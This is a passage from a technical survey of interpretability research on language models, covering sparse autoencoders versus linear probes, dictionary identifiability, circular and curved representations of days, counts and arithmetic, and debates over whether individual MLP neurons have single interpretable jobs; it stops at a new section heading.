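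Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested whether the sparse autoencoder's errors came from its encoder or its dictionary of learned directions. They kept the dictionary and replaced the encoder with FISTA. This hardly helped, because many of the directions did not match the features that had generated the data, and changing the encoder does not correct the dictionary.

More data helped the classical method but not the sparse autoencoders. With 100 features, 10 of them active, and 47 dimensions, 1,000 training examples were enough to raise the classical method's correlation with the true values from about 0.5 to 0.98. But at 5,000 features, even the classical method's learned directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.25 with the true ones, so finding the directions of a large dictionary remains a problem for both methods.

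These experiments assume exactly the additive, sparse code that the methods are designed to find. They show that a linear probe can fail under superposition where a better decoder succeeds, but they don't show how often this happens in a language model.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders on real activity

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether probes work better on the latents of existing sparse autoencoders than on the original activity. They used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as identifying whether a headline came from a front page, and mostly used activity from the language model Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they selected the latents whose average values differed most between the two answers and trained a linear probe on them.

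The comparison simulates a researcher who tries several methods and keeps the one that scores best on validation data. The researcher could choose from logistic regression on the original activity and four other standard methods, with or without probes on latents as additional options. With plenty of balanced data, a probe on latents scored best on validation data in 14 of the 113 tasks, but including these probes slightly lowered the average test score. They also gave no average benefit when training examples were scarce or when one answer was much more common than the other. In a separate comparison with logistic regression, they did not help when some labels were wrong.

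Probes that used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text beat baselines limited to the last token on 19.6% of a sample of tasks, but only on 8.7% once the baselines could also combine information from the whole text.

Latents often did worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed in kind from the training texts. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English with a score of 0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Its score fell to 0.64 after translation into French, where it did not respond to the phrase at all. Its label was accurate for English text, but the latent did not represent the general concept that the label suggests. Removing latents whose descriptions seemed irrelevant to the task recovered only a small part of the performance lost on the new kinds of text.

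This is good evidence against routinely replacing linear probes with these sparse autoencoders when labelled examples are available, but weaker evidence about superposition. Kantamneni and colleagues note that even the model's true features might give a probe only a small advantage, and they do not have those features to test. A probe can also do well because its task needs only one direction, while an autoencoder must reconstruct the whole activity vector.

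Barin-Pacela and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders generalise poorly because their dictionaries are badly learned, not because sparse decoding itself is flawed. Their experiments on language models fit this view but do not test it directly. On eight text classification tasks with Gemma-2-2B, accuracy averaged 95.8% for classical dictionary learning, 95.6% for linear probes on the original activity, and 94.6% for a standard sparse autoencoder. Dictionary learning beat linear probes by only 0.2 percentage points, and the experiments did not hold out any combinations of features for testing.

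Both studies found that existing sparse autoencoders rarely beat a simple probe at detecting a named property. On real data, current dictionaries helped little with ordinary classification. The artificial data show how much a correct dictionary could help with new combinations of concepts. A decisive test would hold out known combinations of concepts in natural text and compare both kinds of decoder on them.

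### When the data determine the dictionary

Even a perfect reconstruction does not guarantee that the learned directions are the right ones. For any invertible matrix $A$,

$$Wf=(WA)(A^{-1}f),$$

so the same activity vectors have infinitely many descriptions with different directions and feature values. Sparsity rules out most of them, because $A^{-1}f$ will usually have many more nonzero entries than $f$. A dictionary is identifiable if the data and the assumptions leave only one possibility, apart from trivial changes such as renumbering the features.

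*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) proves that activity vectors can identify the underlying features under strong conditions. Each input must have at most $K$ active features with nonnegative values, every combination of $K$ features must occur with sufficiently varied values, and different sparse combinations must produce different activity vectors. No other dictionary of the same size that meets the last condition can then describe every activity vector exactly with at most $K$ active features. A dictionary with fewer features must sometimes use at least $2K$ at once. The theorem does not exclude larger dictionaries that also use at most $K$ features per input.

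Peng and colleagues illustrate the idea with someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". The word is efficient until the person has to describe a tree elsewhere and needs a second word meaning "no sidewalk". Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" are better if each occurs without the other, but if they always occur together, the observations give no reason to separate them.

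The same problem arises for any two features that always have the same strength $z$. They contribute $z(w_1+w_2)$ to the activity vector, so $w_1+v$ and $w_2-v$ fit equally well for any vector $v$. A single feature with the direction $w_1+w_2$ also fits equally well, and is sparser. More examples help only if the two features have different strengths in some of them, for instance because one is absent.

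Large overlaps between directions cause a different ambiguity. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), several sparse combinations from the same dictionary can then produce the same activity vector, and large overlaps are likely unavoidable in language models. In such cases, the feature values would remain uncertain even if the directions were learned correctly.

One practical check is to train several sparse autoencoders and compare them. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls a sparse autoencoder identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data give approximately the same directions and feature values, apart from their order and sign. It notes that the values can differ between runs even where the directions seem fairly stable. Agreement between runs is necessary for a unique answer, but training could lead every run to the same wrong one.

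Differences between sparse autoencoders do not prove that underlying features don't exist. Peng and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, a dictionary too small to hold all the features should recover the most common ones first. Dictionaries of different sizes, or trained on different texts, should then overlap only partly.

They tested this on two models that turn texts into vectors, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 had a match in every larger one. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their features, compared with at most 15% for directions from principal component analysis. Some broad features disappeared from medium-sized dictionaries, apparently because they had split into narrower ones, but reappeared in larger dictionaries.

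This is better evidence for stable features than a good reconstruction score, but the agreement might partly reflect the structure of the text. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on language models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. In many settings, especially with larger models, the latents were about as easy to describe as those from trained models, and reconstruction scores were similar. The scores for the descriptions fell to near chance when each occurrence of a word received a new random vector, which suggests that the consistent identity of words explains much of the result.

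However, latents in trained models responded to a wider range of words in later layers, while those in random models remained tied to one or a few words. An average score for how well people or models can describe latents misses this difference, so Heap and colleagues recommend using random networks as a routine control.

Some researchers change the network instead of looking for a better decoder. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes how researchers fine-tuned language models around a fixed sparse autoencoder, forcing the models' activity to be a sparse sum of the autoencoder's directions. The models largely kept their performance. When the directions overlap only slightly, each activity vector has a unique description as a sparse sum. These descriptions are reliable for the modified models, but the original models may have used different features.

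## Variables represented as circles and curves

A linear model can fail on a single variable if the activity vectors for the variable's values lie along a curve, even with no interactions and no interference from other features.

### Seven weekdays on a circle

Number the days from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, and suppose that two units respond to day $d$ with

$$r_1=\cos\frac{2\pi d}{7},\qquad r_2=\sin\frac{2\pi d}{7}.$$

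The seven activity vectors are evenly spaced on a circle, so Monday is as close to Sunday as it is to Tuesday. A linear encoding model with the day number as its only predictor has an $R^2$ of about 0.12 for the first unit and 0.54 for the second. The best linear decoder of the day number, $3-r_1-2.08\,r_2$, has an $R^2$ of 0.66.

| Day | Number | $r_1$ | $r_2$ | Decoded number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
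| Monday | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 2.0 |
| Tuesday | 1 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.8 |
| Wednesday | 2 | −0.22 | 0.97 | 1.2 |
| Thursday | 3 | −0.90 | 0.43 | 3.0 |
| Friday | 4 | −0.90 | −0.43 | 4.8 |
| Saturday | 5 | −0.22 | −0.97 | 5.2 |
| Sunday | 6 | 0.62 | −0.78 | 4.0 |

The largest errors are for Monday and Sunday, which are neighbours on the circle but are numbered furthest apart. The encoding scores also depend on where the week starts. If Friday is day 0, the $R^2$ is 0 for the first unit and 0.66 for the second, although the units respond as before.

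A linear encoding model with $\cos(2\pi d/7)$ and $\sin(2\pi d/7)$ as predictors fits both units perfectly, and it can learn from six days and predict the response to the seventh. A model with a separate predictor for each of the seven days would also fit perfectly, but it could not predict the response to a day missing from the training data. A linear decoder can recover the sine and cosine from the units' responses, and converting them into a day number takes one nonlinear step.

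A linear decoder can also separate any single day from the rest. For a day at angle $\theta$, the weighted sum $r_1\cos\theta+r_2\sin\theta$ is 1 for that day and at most 0.62 for the others. This gap of 0.38 shrinks quickly as a circle holds more values, to 0.13 for twelve months and 0.00015 for 365 dates, so a little noise would make neighbouring dates impossible to tell apart. A group of days is separable from the rest only if the days in it are adjacent. A flat boundary can divide the weekend from the working days, but not Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the rest. Of the 128 dichotomies, 44 are separable.

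### Bell-shaped tuning for orientation

Neuroscientists have long dealt with the same problem in the visual cortex. A bar looks the same after half a turn, so orientations of 1 and 179 degrees are nearly identical. Many neurons in the primary visual cortex have bell-shaped tuning, which means they respond most to one orientation and less as the bar turns away from it. Multiplying the angle in degrees by a weight cannot produce this response.

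Encoding models for orientation therefore use several basis functions, or channels, each with its own preferred orientation. *Investigating the Roles of the Visual and Parietal Cortex*, an fMRI study of working memory, models each voxel's response as a weighted sum of six channels, each shaped like a sine wave raised to the sixth power. If channel $i$ responds to orientation $\theta$ with $\cos^6(\theta-\theta_i)$, and the preferred orientations $\theta_i$ are 0, 30, 60, 90, 120 and 150 degrees, weighted sums of the channels produce exactly the same functions as weighted sums of a constant, the sine and cosine of $2\theta$ and $4\theta$, and the cosine of $6\theta$. The channels are thus equivalent to the weekday predictors with faster waves added, which let the model fit narrower tuning.

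The feature fallacy is therefore a risk here too. Gardner and Liu (2019), in *Inverted Encoding Models Reconstruct an Arbitrary Model Response, Not the Stimulus*, simulated 100 voxels made up of neurons with one preferred orientation each. They then replaced the model's usual channels with two-peaked channels, each a weighted sum of the usual ones. The two models made identical predictions, even for orientations absent from training. When they ran the two-peaked model backwards to estimate channel responses from low-noise voxel data, the estimates had two peaks, although no neuron did. They recommend estimating the probability of each orientation instead, which gave a single peak with either set of channels.

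### Days and months in language models

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, grouped similar directions from sparse autoencoders and plotted the activity that each group reconstructs. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the plots showed days of the week and months of the year in calendar order around circles. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that are either independent or never active together. The latitude and longitude of places could be independent, but the coordinates $r_1$ and $r_2$ of a point on a unit circle cannot be, since $r_1=1$ forces $r_2=0$.

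They then tested whether models use the circles to complete sentences such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31 of 49 weekday problems and 125 of 144 month problems, and Llama 3 8B did about as well. GPT-2 solved only 8 weekday problems, although it also represents weekdays in a circle. In the two larger models, the researchers moved the starting day to another point on the circle and set the rest of the activity vector to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector with one from a prompt about the other day.

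The models could do this task by rotating around the circle, or they could read the starting day from it and compute the answer another way. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, find the second method in Llama-3.1-8B. When asked for the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the activity for this question into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to answer 14. The sum forms around layer 18, at the last token of the prompt, but the researchers could not reliably find a circle for the answer there until layers 22–25.

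The model also uses circles for the addition itself, but with periods of 2, 5 and 10 instead of 7 or 12. Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on plain addition to read out the sines and cosines for these periods, then used the probes to change the model's answers about months, weekdays and hours. They had to make the changes ten times as large as the model's normal signal, so other parts of the model's activity probably contribute too.

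A model that places the seven days on a circle also may not represent the times between them. Engels and colleagues noticed that "very early on Monday" shifts the Monday vector towards Sunday, and "very late" shifts it towards Tuesday, as if the circle represented continuous time. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) reproduced these shifts in Llama-3.1-8B. However, explicit clock times moved the vector by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44–60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving the vector halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted train time by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large change in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours.

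For sentences expressing uncertainty, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the activity mostly stayed in line with one of the two days and moved towards the centre of the circle, so it did not fill the gaps between days either. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. Weekdays are a hard test for continuity because there are only seven of them, and the result may not extend to variables such as colour.

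### Character counts on a rippling curve

Counts can take many more values. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model must track the number of characters in the current line, although its input consists of tokens of different lengths.

A linear probe predicts this count with an $R^2$ of 0.985. But when the researchers averaged the activity vectors for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve rather than a straight line, and it took six dimensions to capture 95% of their variation. A helix shows how both results are possible. Position along a helix can be read from its height, but the other two coordinates rise and fall as it turns, so a linear encoding model with the count as its only predictor would miss most of their variation.

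Ten features from a sparse dictionary follow this curve closely. Each is active for a range of counts, such as 35–55 or 45–65, and the ranges get wider as the count increases. Gurnee and colleagues compare these features to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular location.

They give two reasons why a curve works better than a line. The first is resolution. To keep 150 counts distinguishable on a line, the model would need very large activity vectors for the highest counts. A flat circle would crowd the counts together, as it does the dates of a year, but a curve that bends through several dimensions can keep neighbouring counts apart without long vectors.

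The second reason is that the model must compare the count with the line width. Some attention heads rotate the curve for the count so that it lines up with the curve for the width, with a small offset. The match is then strongest when the line is nearly full. If each quantity had only one dimension, multiplying the two would give a number that keeps growing with the count instead of peaking near the end of the line.

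Interventions support this account. Removing the six-dimensional subspace worsened the model's predictions mainly where the next token was a line break. Replacing the activity for one count with the average activity for another, only within that subspace, changed whether the model broke the line.

### Testing the shape of arithmetic representations

People can easily see a circle or helix in a plot even when another shape would fit the data better. In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) therefore test four claims separately: that a quantity can be decoded, that its values form a particular shape, that the shape belongs to that quantity, and that the model's output depends on it. They gave three language models (GPT-J 6B, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B) pairs of numbers below 100 to add or multiply, and always read the activity at the equals sign. Each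 test case combines a model, a task, a layer, a quantity such as a digit or a carry, and one of three ways to prepare the data.

With unaltered activity, 89% of 1,620 cases were decodable. The criterion was lenient, since it required only that the average activity vectors for different values vary more than they do when the values are shuffled.

For the second claim, each candidate shape is a list of functions of the value $v$, used as predictors in a linear model of the activity. A circle has $\cos\omega v$ and $\sin\omega v$, where $\omega$ sets the period, and a helix adds $v$ itself. A ribbon also adds $v\cos\omega v$ and $v\sin\omega v$, so the radius of the helix can change with the value. A torus combines two circles with different periods. The Bayesian score averages the fit over all weights that the prior allows, which penalises unnecessary flexibility. All 338 comparisons with strong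 support favoured a ribbon or a torus. Since the ribbon includes the circle and the helix as special cases, this refines earlier reports of helices. But the score only compares these candidate shapes, and perhaps none of them is quite right.

The third claim failed most often. In $23\times17=391$, the last digit of the answer depends entirely on $3\times7=21$, so a shape found for the digit may belong to the product. Kumar and colleagues removed the directions of such related quantities and fitted the shapes again. The shape's advantage over a smooth cubic curve grew in only 19% of 1,330 cases. They count the shape as owned in those cases and as inherited in the other 81%. These classifications depend on which related quantities they listed. The method also counts any representation that is a sum of related ones as inherited, so the results don't show that the model fails to represent the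 answer's last digit.

To test the fourth claim, they replaced the activity along the shape's directions with its average. This lowered accuracy by 7.7 percentage points, compared with 12.6 when they did the same for all the directions the probe found. The shape therefore accounts for 61% of the effect with at most five dimensions, while the probe's subspace typically has nine. Owned and inherited shapes affected the output about equally often. Only 46 of the 1,330 cases met all four criteria.

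### Position stored as magnitude

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks to repeat sequences of up to nine tokens. These networks read a sequence one token at a time and carry a single activity vector forward. The smallest networks store a token in the same direction wherever it occurs and encode its position by the size of its contribution to the vector, a code that uses neither separate directions nor a curve.

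A one-unit version for three tokens, each $+1$ or $-1$, is

$$h=x_1+\tfrac12x_2+\tfrac14x_3 .$$

The sign of $h$ gives the first token. Subtracting that token leaves a number whose sign gives the second, and so on. A linear decoder cannot do this. Its best $R^2$ is 0.76 for the first token, 0.19 for the second and 0.05 for the third. The trained networks similarly remove one token at a time, because they receive each output as their next input. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation.

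In networks with 64 units, adding the difference between two token vectors, scaled for the position, replaced a chosen token with 87% accuracy. Swapping a separate linear subspace for each position never worked in these networks. With 1,024 units, the subspace method was 100% accurate, but the scaling method also reached 94%. Success with scaling therefore does not by itself show which code a network uses, and the failure of the linear method in small networks is more informative. Standard linear and nonlinear probes also failed to read the whole sequence at once from the small networks.

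Lack of space probably explains the difference. Giving each combination of 30 possible tokens and nine positions its own direction would take 270 directions, while the onion code needs only 30. However, the onion code suits tasks that recall items in order, and nobody has shown that large language models use it.

### Whether features are still directions

In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) use two versions of the hypothesis from Lewis Smith. The strong version says that all features are linear directions, and the weak version says that some are. If a direction means a single line, the weekday circle and the onion code both contradict the strong version. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, and Lee and colleagues argue that a testable claim must specify the model, the layer, the feature and the data.

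The usual reply is that a feature can have more than one dimension and still be linear. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah proposes two requirements for linearity. Features must combine by adding their vectors, and scaling a vector must change only the intensity of its feature. A circle representing the days of the week can meet both, with Monday as one direction in the plane and Tuesday as another. Engels and colleagues agree that their circles are linear in this sense, because each lies in a low-dimensional linear subspace.

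The onion code is a harder case for this definition. Its token vectors are added together, so a linear encoding model with a predictor for every combination of token and position could describe an idealised version of it. But the code breaks the second requirement, because scaling a token's vector moves the token to another position instead of making it more intense.

The subspace reply also needs a limit on the number of dimensions, because any seven points fit into a six-dimensional subspace. Fitting seven days into two dimensions, or most of the variation among 150 counts into six, is a real restriction.

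Peng and colleagues defend a stricter view, in which every feature has a single direction and curves arise from the way features occur together. They reproduced curved arrangements using only the values of features from a sparse autoencoder, without their directions. Gurnee and colleagues consider a curve and a set of ten features to be equivalent descriptions for character counts. The curve is simpler, but a researcher has to know which variable it represents, whereas a sparse dictionary can reveal the ten features without that knowledge.

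The main difficulty in fitting a linear encoding model is finding the right functions of a variable. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) describes a probe that searches for functions that a weighted sum of the activity can predict, instead of assuming sines and cosines. For dates, the most predictable function was very close to the year itself. For places in the United States, three functions were much more predictable than the rest, although two numbers, latitude and longitude, are enough to specify a place.

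## What individual neurons reveal in trained networks

Researchers turned to learned dictionaries partly because the individual neurons of trained networks seemed impossible to interpret, and superposition was the leading explanation. In 2026, several groups re-examined neurons in current language models and reported that most are fairly easy to describe.

### Why researchers gave up on single neurons

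The most famous polysemantic unit is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata recalls a second example that he and Chris Olah found in 2019. A car detector in the same network seemed to spread into a set of dog-detecting neurons. They concluded that the network was storing the car feature across unrelated neurons for later layers to recover, and published this circuit as the original example of superposition.

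Individual neurons in language models appeared even harder to interpret. In a 2023 project at OpenAI, GPT-4 read passages that activated a neuron in the older model GPT-2 and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron detects. It then used only that explanation to predict the neuron's activity on other text. Of about 307,000 neurons, only 5,203, or 1.7%, had an explanation that captured more than half of the variance. Anthropic (2023) studied a small one-layer model and concluded that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding. The median neuron in that model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

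Neurons can also seem easier to interpret than they are. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the sentences that most strongly activate a neuron in the language model BERT often seemed to share a theme, but the theme changed when the sentences came from a different dataset. Random directions in the space of activity vectors also gave coherent top examples. Similar sentences have similar activity vectors, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble one another. A coherent list of top examples is therefore weak evidence about a neuron unless random directions do worse on the same test.

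### Signs, strong activations and outputs

Most neurons in a language model are in its MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. These layers read from and add to the residual stream, a running activity vector that carries information through the model. In many current models, neuron $i$ computes

$$a_i=\mathrm{SiLU}(g_i\cdot x)\,(u_i\cdot x),\qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z)=\frac{z}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $x$ is the (rescaled) residual stream, and then adds $a_i w_i$ to the stream. The vectors $g_i$, $u_i$ and $w_i$ are fixed after training. The first factor works as a gate, because SiLU is close to $z$ for large positive $z$ and close to zero for large negative $z$. Multiplying two weighted sums makes the neuron mix them nonlinearly, even if it detects only one thing.

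If the gate's input is 3, the activation is 5.7 when the other sum is 2 and −5.7 when it is −2. If the gate's input is −3, the activation's magnitude is only about 0.28 in both cases. Such a neuron can therefore respond strongly in two directions, with opposite effects on the residual stream. Cammarata calls these directions poles and counts their jobs separately. A neuron with positive activations for Colorado and negative ones for cooking has two jobs, one for each pole.

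Recent studies also concentrate on strong activations, and their results can depend heavily on the cutoff. Suppose a neuron's activation is 10 for one topic and 4 for each of twenty others, and each topic occurs in one token out of 1,000. The strongest 0.1% of its activations all come from the first topic, so the neuron seems to respond to that topic alone. Among the strongest 2.1%, that topic accounts for only one activation in 21. Researchers who ignore the weaker activations have to show that the model does not depend on them.

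The largest change is to look at what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that responds to two dissimilar questions, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron pushes the model towards the token "John". An automated description of what activates this neuron does not mention John. The sign of the activation also matters here, because the gate is open only for negative activations, so the neuron adds $-w_i$.

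Researchers can even study neurons without running the model on any text. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) compare a neuron's weights with the vectors for all the tokens in the model's vocabulary. They observe that neurons with one coherent concept have high kurtosis, the measure that helped determine which features share dimensions in the toy networks. If a neuron matched 10 tokens out of 100,000 equally well and the rest not at all, its kurtosis would be 10,000, compared with 3 for a bell curve. Their method, ROTATE, optimises rotations of the weights to separate the concepts in less coherent neurons.

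### Small circuits for subject–verb agreement

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how many neurons it takes to explain one behaviour. They gave Llama 3.1 8B incomplete sentences such as "The parents" and measured how strongly the model preferred "are" to "is". Other sentences put a second noun between the subject and the missing verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". For each of the four sentence types, they used 300 pairs of singular and plural examples to find a circuit and 40 held-out pairs to test it.

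Let $m(C)$ be the average preference for the correct verb when only the neurons in circuit $C$ respond normally and the researchers hold all the others at their average activations. With an empty circuit, every neuron stays at its average. The circuit's faithfulness is

$$\frac{m(C)-m(\text{empty})}{m(\text{full model})-m(\text{empty})}.$$

A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit alone reproduces the model's full preference. The researchers also did the reverse, fixing the circuit's neurons at their averages and letting the rest respond normally. If the circuit contains everything relevant, the same formula gives 0.

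There are too many possible sets of neurons to test them all, so Arora and colleagues ranked the neurons by their estimated effect. For each neuron, they multiplied the change in its activation between the singular and plural sentences by the rate at which the verb preference changes with that activation. Their most successful method, RelP, computes this rate after replacing each nonlinear step with a linear one that gives the same result on the current input. It also halves the rate wherever the model multiplies two quantities. Without this rule, the method would credit each factor of a product $ab$ with all of $ab$, for a total of $2ab$.

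About 200 neurons chosen in this way gave almost perfect scores on both tests, and about 100 were enough to control the model's choice of verb. These counts include a neuron once for each token on which it is active. The model has about 459,000 MLP neurons in total. Circuits made of sparse autoencoder features were no smaller for the same accuracy.

Earlier comparisons used the MLP layer's output, the vector it adds to the residual stream, instead of its neurons' activations, which is partly why they favoured sparse autoencoders. Adding up $a_iw_i$ over all neurons spreads each neuron's contribution across the output's coordinates. With an older ranking method, circuits of output coordinates had to be about 100 times as large as circuits of neurons. This fits the earlier point about privileged bases, since the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately but not on each output coordinate.

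Arora and colleagues also examined questions that ask for the capital of the state containing a given city. Small sets of neurons represented intermediate steps, such as the state, and changing their activations changed the model's answer.

This is strong evidence that neurons can be good units for tracing a particular computation, but weaker evidence of how many functions each neuron has. A neuron that helps distinguish singular from plural subjects could serve an unrelated function in a chemistry text and still belong in the circuit.

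### How many jobs a neuron has

After preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata and his colleagues put the share of poles with a single main job at about 90%, though many of these also have minor, related uses. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. If the two poles of a neuron were independent, about 81% of neurons would have one main job at each pole. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, but presents the essay as a working hypothesis and the 90% as a rough guide.

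He attributes most of the remaining apparent polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to detect additional, related patterns during training. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Other cases came from faults in the tools. A neuron for the Titanic seemed to have unrelated functions because the software analyzed only the preceding text, while the neuron was often detecting that the next word was "boat".

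*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides more systematic evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model divides the neurons in each MLP layer into groups called experts and sends each token to only a few of them. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations to zero on every pass raised the model's loss by 2.9%. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. At a loss of 2, this rise would lower the typical probability of the correct token by about 6%.

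To count a neuron's functions, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons caused each activation and which later neurons used it, then grouped activations with similar causes and effects into modes. This avoids some arguments about whether two texts are related, because different texts can belong to the same mode if the model processes them in the same way. They used random directions as a baseline for this analysis. Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for the overwhelming share of their effect, though they acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic.

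They also had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write descriptions of them, then tested the descriptions. Given only a description, a judge model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In another test, they removed a neuron and then replaced its strong activations with values that a model simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. Agents could also use the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

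The 95% is less impressive if a neuron is rarely active. If the judge is wrong 5% of the time on both kinds of passage, and the neuron responds to one passage in 1,000, only about 2% of the passages the judge picks out would activate the neuron. A description of a random direction might also distinguish that direction's top passages from random text, for the reason Bolukbasi and colleagues found. The simulation test is harder to pass because it requires the right activation at each token and measures the effect on the model, but it covers only strong activations.

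Shone and Dunlap examined neurons' outputs and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is a share of cases, not of neurons, and it counts only concepts contributed at the same time, which is a fairly strict criterion. A neuron whose output suggests "John" in every context would not be counted, however varied the inputs that activate it. The result is therefore compatible with the earlier finding that many neurons respond to unrelated inputs, but it makes that finding less worrying for someone who wants to know what a neuron does.

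They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. But these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so people could still make sense of how the model recalled it.

In a companion article, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons for practical tasks without training anything new. Neurons chosen by their inputs and outputs generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding a neuron's output vector to the residual stream changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. Neurons are therefore useful when no labelled data is available, but there is still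 reason to use ordinary probes when it is.

### Larger models, other texts and finer distinctions

The result for the weakest 92.2% of activations comes from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers measured how many of the strongest activations they had to keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. The table covers the dense models, which use all their neurons on every token.

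| Model family | Parameters | Neurons kept per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grows 36-fold, so the number to keep still rises steeply. Part of this increase may come from setting the limit at a 2.9% rise in loss, which allows less absolute error in larger models because their loss is usually lower.

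These counts weaken the case for explaining a whole prediction with a short list of neurons. Arora and colleagues could use 200 neurons because they asked only why the model preferred one verb form to another. Preserving all of a model's predictions takes tens or hundreds of thousands. The counts do not show that individual neurons serve several functions, since a larger model may use more concepts for each token.

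The mixture-of-experts model also looks sparser than it is. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts but left another expert, which processes every token, intact. inneratom-ai calculates that, with this expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons, or 12% when all of them compete in one ranking. The router may also make neurons look more selective by sending similar tokens to the same expert. In two other models, neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering algorithm, rather than the router, grouped the tokens. This result may not apply to the model Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

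The choice of text also adds uncertainty. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, argues that explanations are most valuable when they predict behaviour in unfamiliar situations. The post suggests testing neurons on gibberish, system prompts, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. Bolukbasi and colleagues raised the same concern, since a description that fits ordinary web text may fail on other material. Text written to activate a neuron very strongly goes beyond the original data, but it tests only whether the described input activates the neuron and cannot reveal other inputs that also do.

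Whether a neuron has one job or several depends on how finely the researcher distinguishes concepts. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for "tornado". Judged by meaning, these are two jobs, but the words share an ending. Cammarata notes that including weaker activations tends to add related things. The Titanic neuron, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. He argues that the exact percentage matters less than why things share a neuron.

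But connections are easy to find after the fact. Each step from "iy" to "do it yourself" makes sense, but similar steps could link almost any two concepts. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars share. If so, the neuron should also respond to V shapes in pictures of other things. For language models, researchers could combine the top examples of two unrelated neurons and check how often raters still find a single job. If raters often do, the 90% figure would be much weaker evidence that neurons have single jobs.

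The same article reports criticism from other researchers. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that more than 99.99% of what happens inside the best models is still not understood. Neel Nanda, one of the researchers behind the Othello result, found the work interesting but did not think it changed the big picture much. Hilton's objection is about how much of a model people have explained, which could be almost nothing even if most of its neurons were readable.

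### Superposition in neurons and in the residual stream

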